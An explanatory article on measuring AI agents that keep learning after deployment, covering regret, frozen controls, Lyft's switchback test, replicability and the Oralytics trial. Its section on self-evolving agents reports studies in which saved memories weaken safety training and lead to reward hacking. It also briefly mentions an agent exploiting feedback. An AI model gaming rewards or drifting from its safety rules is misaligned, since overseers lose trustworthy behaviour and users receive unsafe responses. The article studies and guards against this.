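|---|---|---|
| The agent's own actions | Customers learn to solve easy problems, so the remaining questions are harder | A group of customers with a different assistant |
| Outside dynamics | A tax deadline brings a rush of billing questions | A comparison over the same weeks |
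| Changed goals | Managers decide that complaints matter twice as much | Old outcomes scored with the new reward |
| Novelty | The firm launches a product that no past customer asked about | A separate score for unfamiliar questions |

Changing an agent's goals can make it look worse even as it improves. Suppose the firm gave the assistant one point for each problem solved last year and subtracted 20 for each serious complaint. The assistant solved 1,000 problems with 10 complaints, for a reward of 800. This year it solved 1,100 with 12 complaints, but the firm now subtracts 40 per complaint, so the reward is 620. Last year's results would have earned 600 with the new penalty, so the assistant has improved.

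Novelty includes what Behdin and colleagues call "black swan" events, which are rare, very harmful outcomes that an agent may treat as impossible because it has never seen one. An average over ordinary weeks gives no information about these events.

### Learning continually or retraining a frozen version

Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning. Their argument applies when an agent still receives a reward signal after release but can't reach the best possible policy, either because it can't represent that policy or because finding it would take too much data or computing power. Any fixed policy can then be improved, and the reward helps the agent find improvements. A checkers program that plays perfectly has nothing left to learn, but few systems that deal with people are in that position.

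Behdin and colleagues illustrate the argument with a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. They compared an agent that learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps with a fixed copy of its policy, which they refreshed every 30,000 steps. The fixed copies eventually performed as well as the learner on an ordinary pendulum, but when the joint rusted, they lacked the force to raise the pendulum and their performance declined. The same pattern appeared across 30 runs. The result depends on how fast the joint rusts and how often the policy is copied, since more frequent copies would have been less out of date. The researchers say that tuning the learning rate might also narrow the gap.

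The main advantage of a frozen policy is that customers get the version the firm tested. Engineers can look for its failures before release without worrying that next week's data will create new ones. Behdin and colleagues reply that the world changes anyway, so a frozen policy either gets worse or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. This is a good argument against testing a system once and then leaving it alone, but it doesn't show that unsupervised updates are safer than tested ones.

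The argument also requires a reliable reward. Behdin and colleagues mention click-through and acceptance rates as reliable feedback that companies often fail to use, but Composer found ways to exploit similar feedback. Behdin and colleagues accept that regular retraining is also a learning rule, but they object that people decide when and how it happens, which limits the agent to what those people know.

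For most firms, then, the practical choice is how often to update. Suppose performance falls by d percentage points a week after each retraining, and retraining and testing a new version costs as much as losing C points for one week. With k weeks between versions, the average weekly loss is

dk/2 + C/k

which is lowest when k = √(2C/d). If d is 0.5 and C is 4, the firm should retrain every four weeks. If automated tests reduce C to 0.25, it should retrain every week. C has to include the expected harm from bad updates that pass the tests, and for a release agent that harm could be large enough to justify updating once or twice a year.

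### Regret when the best action changes

An agent's regret depends on the benchmark the firm chooses. Static regret, the usual measure for bandits, compares the agent with the best single action for the whole period, while dynamic regret compares it with the best action in each round. If action A is better for three weeks and B is better afterwards, the dynamic benchmark switches from A to B, while the static benchmark uses the same action throughout.

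| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 42 |
| Reward for B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 45 |
| Best reward each week | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 57 |
| Agent's action | A | A | A | A | B | B | |
| Agent's reward | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 52 |

The best single action is B, so the agent's static regret is 45 − 52 = −7. Its dynamic regret is 57 − 52 = 5, because it switched one week late. An agent that always chose B would have a static regret of zero and a dynamic regret of 12. If the firm looked only at static regret, it would miss this failure to adapt.

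Dynamic regret can be too demanding, though. If a coin toss determined each week's better action, no agent could reliably predict it, and even the best one would accumulate dynamic regret forever.

A firm usually can't calculate either measure in deployment. As Gazi and colleagues point out, true regret depends on the value of the optimal policy, which nobody knows. The table also holds only if choosing A in week 1 doesn't affect what B would earn in week 4. If releases tire customers or leave engineers with repairs, each sequence of actions would have its own rewards. Regret is therefore more useful in simulations, where researchers can compute the benchmark, than as a weekly figure for managers.

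### Comparing with a version that doesn't learn

In deployment, the firm can instead measure how much learning has helped compared with not learning. Suppose its assistant solved 70% of problems in January and, after months of retraining, solves 74% in June. The firm also kept a frozen copy of the January version for a random group of customers, and that copy has gone from 70% to 76%. The effect of learning is

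(74 − 70) − (76 − 70) = −2

Learning made the assistant two percentage points worse, although its results improved by four points from January to June. Perhaps the firm made its website clearer, which left customers with easier questions for either assistant. Learning can also help while conditions get harder. If the learning assistant had fallen from 70% to 66% while the frozen one fell to 60%, learning would have added six points.

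The frozen version is a concurrent control because it runs at the same time and under the same conditions as the learning version, whereas an estimate from old logs reflects past conditions. The agents in both groups should have the same information about products and prices, unless the firm also wants to measure the effect of updating that information. Each customer should stay in the same group throughout, so that any slow effects on their behaviour are attributed to the correct version.

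The firm needs about 7,300 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 74% and 76%. It can collect that many in four weeks if it gives the frozen assistant 10% of its 20,000 weekly conversations.

The frozen control also can't show whether the firm is updating at the right pace. The firm needs a third group, whose assistant is updated on a different schedule, to test that. If monthly and daily updates both beat the frozen version by five points, the daily updates add cost and risk without any measurable benefit over monthly ones.

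### Lyft's switchback test

Comparing groups of users fails when the groups affect each other, as they do in a ride-hailing market. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft tested its driver-matching system.

The system estimates what an average driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the estimate is $225. The value of a trip is roughly

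fare + value of the destination − value of the starting point

A $45 fare to a place valued at $200 is therefore worth 45 + 200 − 225 = $20, ignoring discounting and cancellations. Every few seconds, the software chooses the set of matches with the highest total value, then uses the results to update its estimates. In Miami, the estimates rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when many people wanted rides and few drivers were working. They returned to similar levels a few days later.

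Suppose 10% of ride requests get no driver under the old system and 9% under the new one. If Lyft assigned half of its riders to each system, the new system would move drivers to better places, which would help riders in both groups. About 9.5% of requests in each group might then get no driver, and the test would show no difference.

Lyft instead used a switchback test, which turns the new system on and off for a whole region. In a simplified version of the design, software randomly assigns one system to the first hour of each pair of hours and the other to the second. The following week, it reverses the order. Each system therefore gets the same hours of the week equally often, which cancels out regular patterns such as the Monday rush. A one-off event like a concert can still favour one system by chance, so the test needs many regions and weeks.

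The effects of one system also continue after the switch, because drivers are still where that system sent them. Azagirre and colleagues discarded the data around each switch, but most measures took two to three hours to stabilise, so they needed blocks of more than four hours. If a firm discards the first three hours of each block, four-hour blocks give it 42 blocks a week with one usable hour each, and eight-hour blocks give it 21 with five usable hours each. Both are far fewer than the 168 blocks that hourly switching would provide.

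Lyft ran the test for about a month across all its markets. Requests that were not matched with a driver fell by 13%, riders cancelled 3% less often, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Azagirre and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked for Lyft, based the revenue estimate of over $30 million a year on the company's internal models.

This is good evidence that the new system beat the old one, but weaker evidence that continual learning helped. The old system ignored where a trip would leave the driver, so the test measures the combined benefit of looking ahead and updating constantly. Behdin and colleagues credit the system's ability to adapt, but to isolate that effect, Lyft would have needed to test a system that looked ahead using last month's estimates. A switchback test also can't measure effects that take months, such as drivers leaving the platform, because every driver works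 under both systems.

The customer-service firm could use a switchback test if its assistants share a queue for human staff. It would switch all customers from one assistant to the other each day, and discard data from the hours when staff were still working through the previous assistant's backlog.

### When repeated trials disagree

Even a well-controlled test of a learning agent may produce a different result when repeated. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen no matter how many people take part.

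In the simplest example, an algorithm decides twice whether to treat each person, for instance by sending a message. The message has no effect the first time and lowers the reward by 0.25 the second time, as it might if people had tired of it. Without a message, the average reward is zero. The algorithm sends the first message to a random half of the people, compares the two halves, and uses the result to choose the second action for everyone.

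The ε-greedy algorithm usually picks the action that looks better and otherwise picks at random. With ε = 0.1, it sends the second message to 95% of people if sending the first message looked better than not sending it, and to 5% otherwise. Because the first message had no effect, which of these happens is random.

| First comparison | People who get the second message | Average reward over both decisions |
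|---|---|---|
| Messages look better | 95% | −0.119 |
| No message looks better | 5% | −0.006 |

About half of all trials end in each row. More participants make the first comparison more precise, but it still has no true winner. With Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best, the share of people who get the second message can fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 trials of 100,000 people with each algorithm, the average reward still varied from trial to trial, sometimes above and sometimes below the −0.0625 that sending messages at random would earn.

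The usual confidence interval reveals little about how the same algorithm would perform in another trial. With 100,000 people and rewards that have a standard deviation of 1, a 95% interval extends only about 0.006 either side of the average. One team would report −0.119 and another −0.006, both with apparently excellent precision, and each interval would be accurate for its own trial.

This can happen even when conditions stay the same. In a second example, the effect of treatment follows a curve, but both the algorithm and the later analysis assume a straight line. The estimated treatment coefficient was positive in some simulated trials and negative in others, and raising the number of people from 100,000 to a million hardly reduced the variation.

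Zhang and colleagues call a bandit algorithm replicable if the policies it learns in separate trials become more and more alike as the number of people grows. An algorithm can meet this condition by responding gradually to evidence. Softmax exploration, for example, can send messages with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−D/τ))

where D is the estimated benefit of a message and τ controls how strongly the algorithm reacts. In the first example with 100,000 people, D would typically be within 0.006 of zero. With τ = 0.1, the algorithm would send the second message to between 48% and 52% of people, and most trials would have an average reward between −0.061 and −0.065. The drawback is that the algorithm also reacts less strongly when one action really is slightly better.

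A single successful deployment is therefore evidence about the policy that emerged from it. If the firm freezes that policy and tests it on new customers, the chance events that produced it no longer matter much. But if the firm plans to start the same learning algorithm in another country, it needs to know how much the results vary between runs. To find out, it could randomly divide its customers into ten groups and let a separate copy of the algorithm learn from each. In the ε-greedy example with 100,000 people in total, the standard error calculated from differences between the ten copies would be about 0.018, eight times the figure from the usual formula. However, each copy would have only a tenth of the data to learn from.

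### Oralytics in its trial

The designers of Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, planned for these problems. Their algorithm, a smoothed form of Thompson sampling, keeps the probability of sending a message away from 0 and 1. Trella and colleagues report a trial of 79 people between September 2023 and July 2024, in which the algorithm updated its model every Sunday.

A clinical trial can't change its treatment whenever a server fails, because other researchers wouldn't know what the participants received. The team therefore set up fallback procedures in advance. Every morning, the software sent each phone a schedule for the rest of the participant's 70 days. If the phone failed to get an update, it followed the last schedule it had received. If the software couldn't create a schedule, it chose each action with a probability of 50%. If data were missing or damaged, the software stored them but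 didn't learn from them.

The team needed all three procedures. Seven faults affected the algorithm's software during the trial. The two largest were two-day outages that affected 23 and 24 people, whose phones continued with their old schedules. Despite the precautions, an engineering fault left the records of seven participants unusable.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* describes how the trial team classified possible faults. Red faults endanger participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, for example if someone gets far too many messages. Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalising its choices. Green faults do no lasting damage as long as the team records them. In one yellow fault, the algorithm's requests for data exceeded a limit as more people joined the trial, so it received empty responses. In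 a green fault, another part of the system stopped waiting too soon and sent some phones blank schedules. Clinic staff noticed that few participants had messages scheduled. Without a record of the affected times, an analyst might have concluded that the algorithm had chosen to send nothing.

After the trial, Trella and colleagues asked whether the algorithm had learned anything. They tracked its estimate of the benefit of a message, divided by the uncertainty of that estimate, from week to week. This ratio can rise steadily even if messages have no effect. Each update uses all the earlier data, so a run of lucky results in the first weeks continues to influence the estimate.

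To check for this, they fitted a simulation to the 72 participants with usable data. For each of 16 situations, they removed any benefit of messages in that situation and simulated the trial 500 times. If the line from the real trial looked like the simulated ones, chance was enough to explain it.

| Situation | What the algorithm seemed to learn | Compared with simulations without a benefit |
|---|---|---|
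| Evening, 28 seconds of brushing on average, few recent messages, app not opened the day before | Messages help | Clearly different |
| Morning, 100 seconds, more messages, app opened | Messages don't help | Clearly different |
| Morning, 28 seconds, more messages, app not opened | Messages help | Much the same |

The third line had been rising convincingly, and the team might have designed the next version around it without the simulations. The result for the second situation may partly reflect the reward's penalty for frequent messages, since brushing time and message rate in that situation were just below the thresholds. Also, with a 5% threshold, about one of the 16 situations checked would look like real learning by chance even if messages never helped.

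The same simulation suggested that sharing one model across participants had been only slightly better than using a separate model for each person, with average brushing quality of 69.7 seconds versus 69.4 seconds.

None of this shows whether Oralytics improved participants' teeth, because all of them had the algorithm. The team planned a second trial, to start in spring 2025, that would randomly assign people to ordinary dental care with or without the app.

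### Checking the results every week

A firm with a frozen control will want to check the results often, in case the learning agent starts doing harm. But an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for one check at a time chosen in advance. If two versions are equally good and the firm checks 50 times at evenly spaced times, the chance that at least one confidence interval will wrongly show a difference is about 32%.

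A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however often the firm checks. Suppose that each week the firm randomly pairs 1,000 customers of the learning assistant with 1,000 customers of the frozen one. A pair scores 1 if only the learning assistant solved the problem, −1 if only the frozen one did, and 0 otherwise. After n pairs, one such sequence extends

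(1/n) × √((n + ρ) × ln((n + ρ) / (ρα²)))

either side of the average score. Here α is 0.05, and ρ is a number that the firm fixes in advance to decide when the intervals will be relatively narrow. The table uses ρ = 1,000, and both kinds of interval allow for the largest possible variation between pairs.

| Time | Pairs | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1,000 | ±6.2 points | ±11.6 points |
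| 10 weeks | 10,000 | ±2.0 points | ±3.0 points |
| 50 weeks | 50,000 | ±0.9 points | ±1.4 points |

The firm gives up some precision so that it can stop the test as soon as an interval excludes zero. The method still works if the assistant learns from earlier customers, as long as assignment is random and customers in the same week don't affect one another. It also works if the true difference changes over time, but the interval then describes the average difference so far.

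That average can hide a recent decline. Suppose the learning assistant is three points better than the frozen one for 40 weeks, then three points worse for the next ten. The average is still +1.8, with an interval from about 0.4 to 3.2, so the firm would conclude that learning helps even though the learning assistant has performed worse for the last ten weeks. The firm should start an additional sequence every quarter and divide the 5% error rate among all the sequences. It should also leave out recent pairs until late complaints have had time to arrive.

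### Agents that learn unsafe habits

Some language-model agents learn from experience without retraining. They save notes about past tasks, reusable code or instructions to themselves, and read these before the next task. The model stays the same, so a firm that tests only new models would never test what the agents have learned.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested what such memories do to safety. The researchers gave a coding agent dangerous programming requests, with and without strategies drawn from its past work. In a second experiment, they gave several models records of past successes and failures, some written by the researchers, and had a person and another AI model judge the responses. Some models gave unsafe responses with memory, but none did in three runs without it. The researchers found that memory could weaken safety training and lead to reward hacking during deployment.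 They also found that a few particular experiences could trigger the behaviour, so a firm may not see a gradual decline first. The handwritten memories show that the problem can occur, but not how often it would with real users.

Removing harmful conversations from memory may not be enough to keep an agent safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe in high-stakes situations even when all their experience came from harmless tasks. The study attributes this to records that focus on getting tasks done. Such records can give an agent hundreds of examples of completing a request but few of refusing one.

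Testing an agent before and after it learns can't prove that its memory caused a failure. *SEABench* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier work and proposes a benchmark that traces failures to specific changes the agent made to itself over long periods. A firm can run a simpler check. Suppose an agent responded unsafely in 30 of 1,000 test runs last spring and does so in 100 of 1,000 now. The firm removes everything the agent has saved since spring and repeats today's test. If it finds 40 unsafe responses, the saved experience accounts for about 60 of the 70 extra failures, and something else, such as a changed tool, accounts for the rest.

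Small losses can also add up, as in bio-creep. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if each generation of an agent follows its safety rules 1% less often than the one before, compliance falls by about 40% over 50 generations, since 0.99⁵⁰ is 0.605. The 1% figure is hypothetical, and a real decline need not be steady. The paper also cites research in which safety seemed manageable until it suddenly collapsed.

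The calculation does help to show why a firm should keep the original agent and compare every later version with it. If an agent refuses 95% of dangerous requests, detecting a 1% relative decline in one generation would take about 9,000 test requests for each version. After ten such declines, the refusal rate would be 86%, and about 160 requests for each version would be enough to distinguish the latest version from the original. The firm should use test requests that the agent can't save to its memory.

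### A minimum evaluation record

The firm can answer most of these questions only if it has stored the right information. The Oralytics team saved the probability of each action, the random seeds, and all code changes. *Monitoring Fidelity* also recommends saving each updated policy and the data that produced it. A minimum record for the customer-service firm might contain the following.

| Entry | What to record |
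|---|---|
| Subject | Whether the test judges one version or the procedure that produces versions |
| Outcome | The measure of success, when it is complete, and how the firm treats missing answers |
| Decisions | The situation, action, probability and raw outcomes for each decision |
| Updates | Every policy or saved memory, the data behind it, the code version and the random seeds |
| Changes in conditions | Dates of new products, new tools, other releases and changes to the reward |
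| Control | The frozen version, how the firm assigned users or time periods to it, and any data it discarded |
| Interruptions | Fallbacks, overrides and failed updates, with the users and times affected |
| Result | The difference from the control, overall and for the latest quarter, with intervals that allow for repeated checks |
| Repeatability | Results from separate copies of the algorithm, or from simulations in which there is nothing to learn |
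| Safety | The same tests on the original, previous and current versions, with and without saved experience |
| Stopping rule | The result that would end learning, the version that would take over, and the person responsible |
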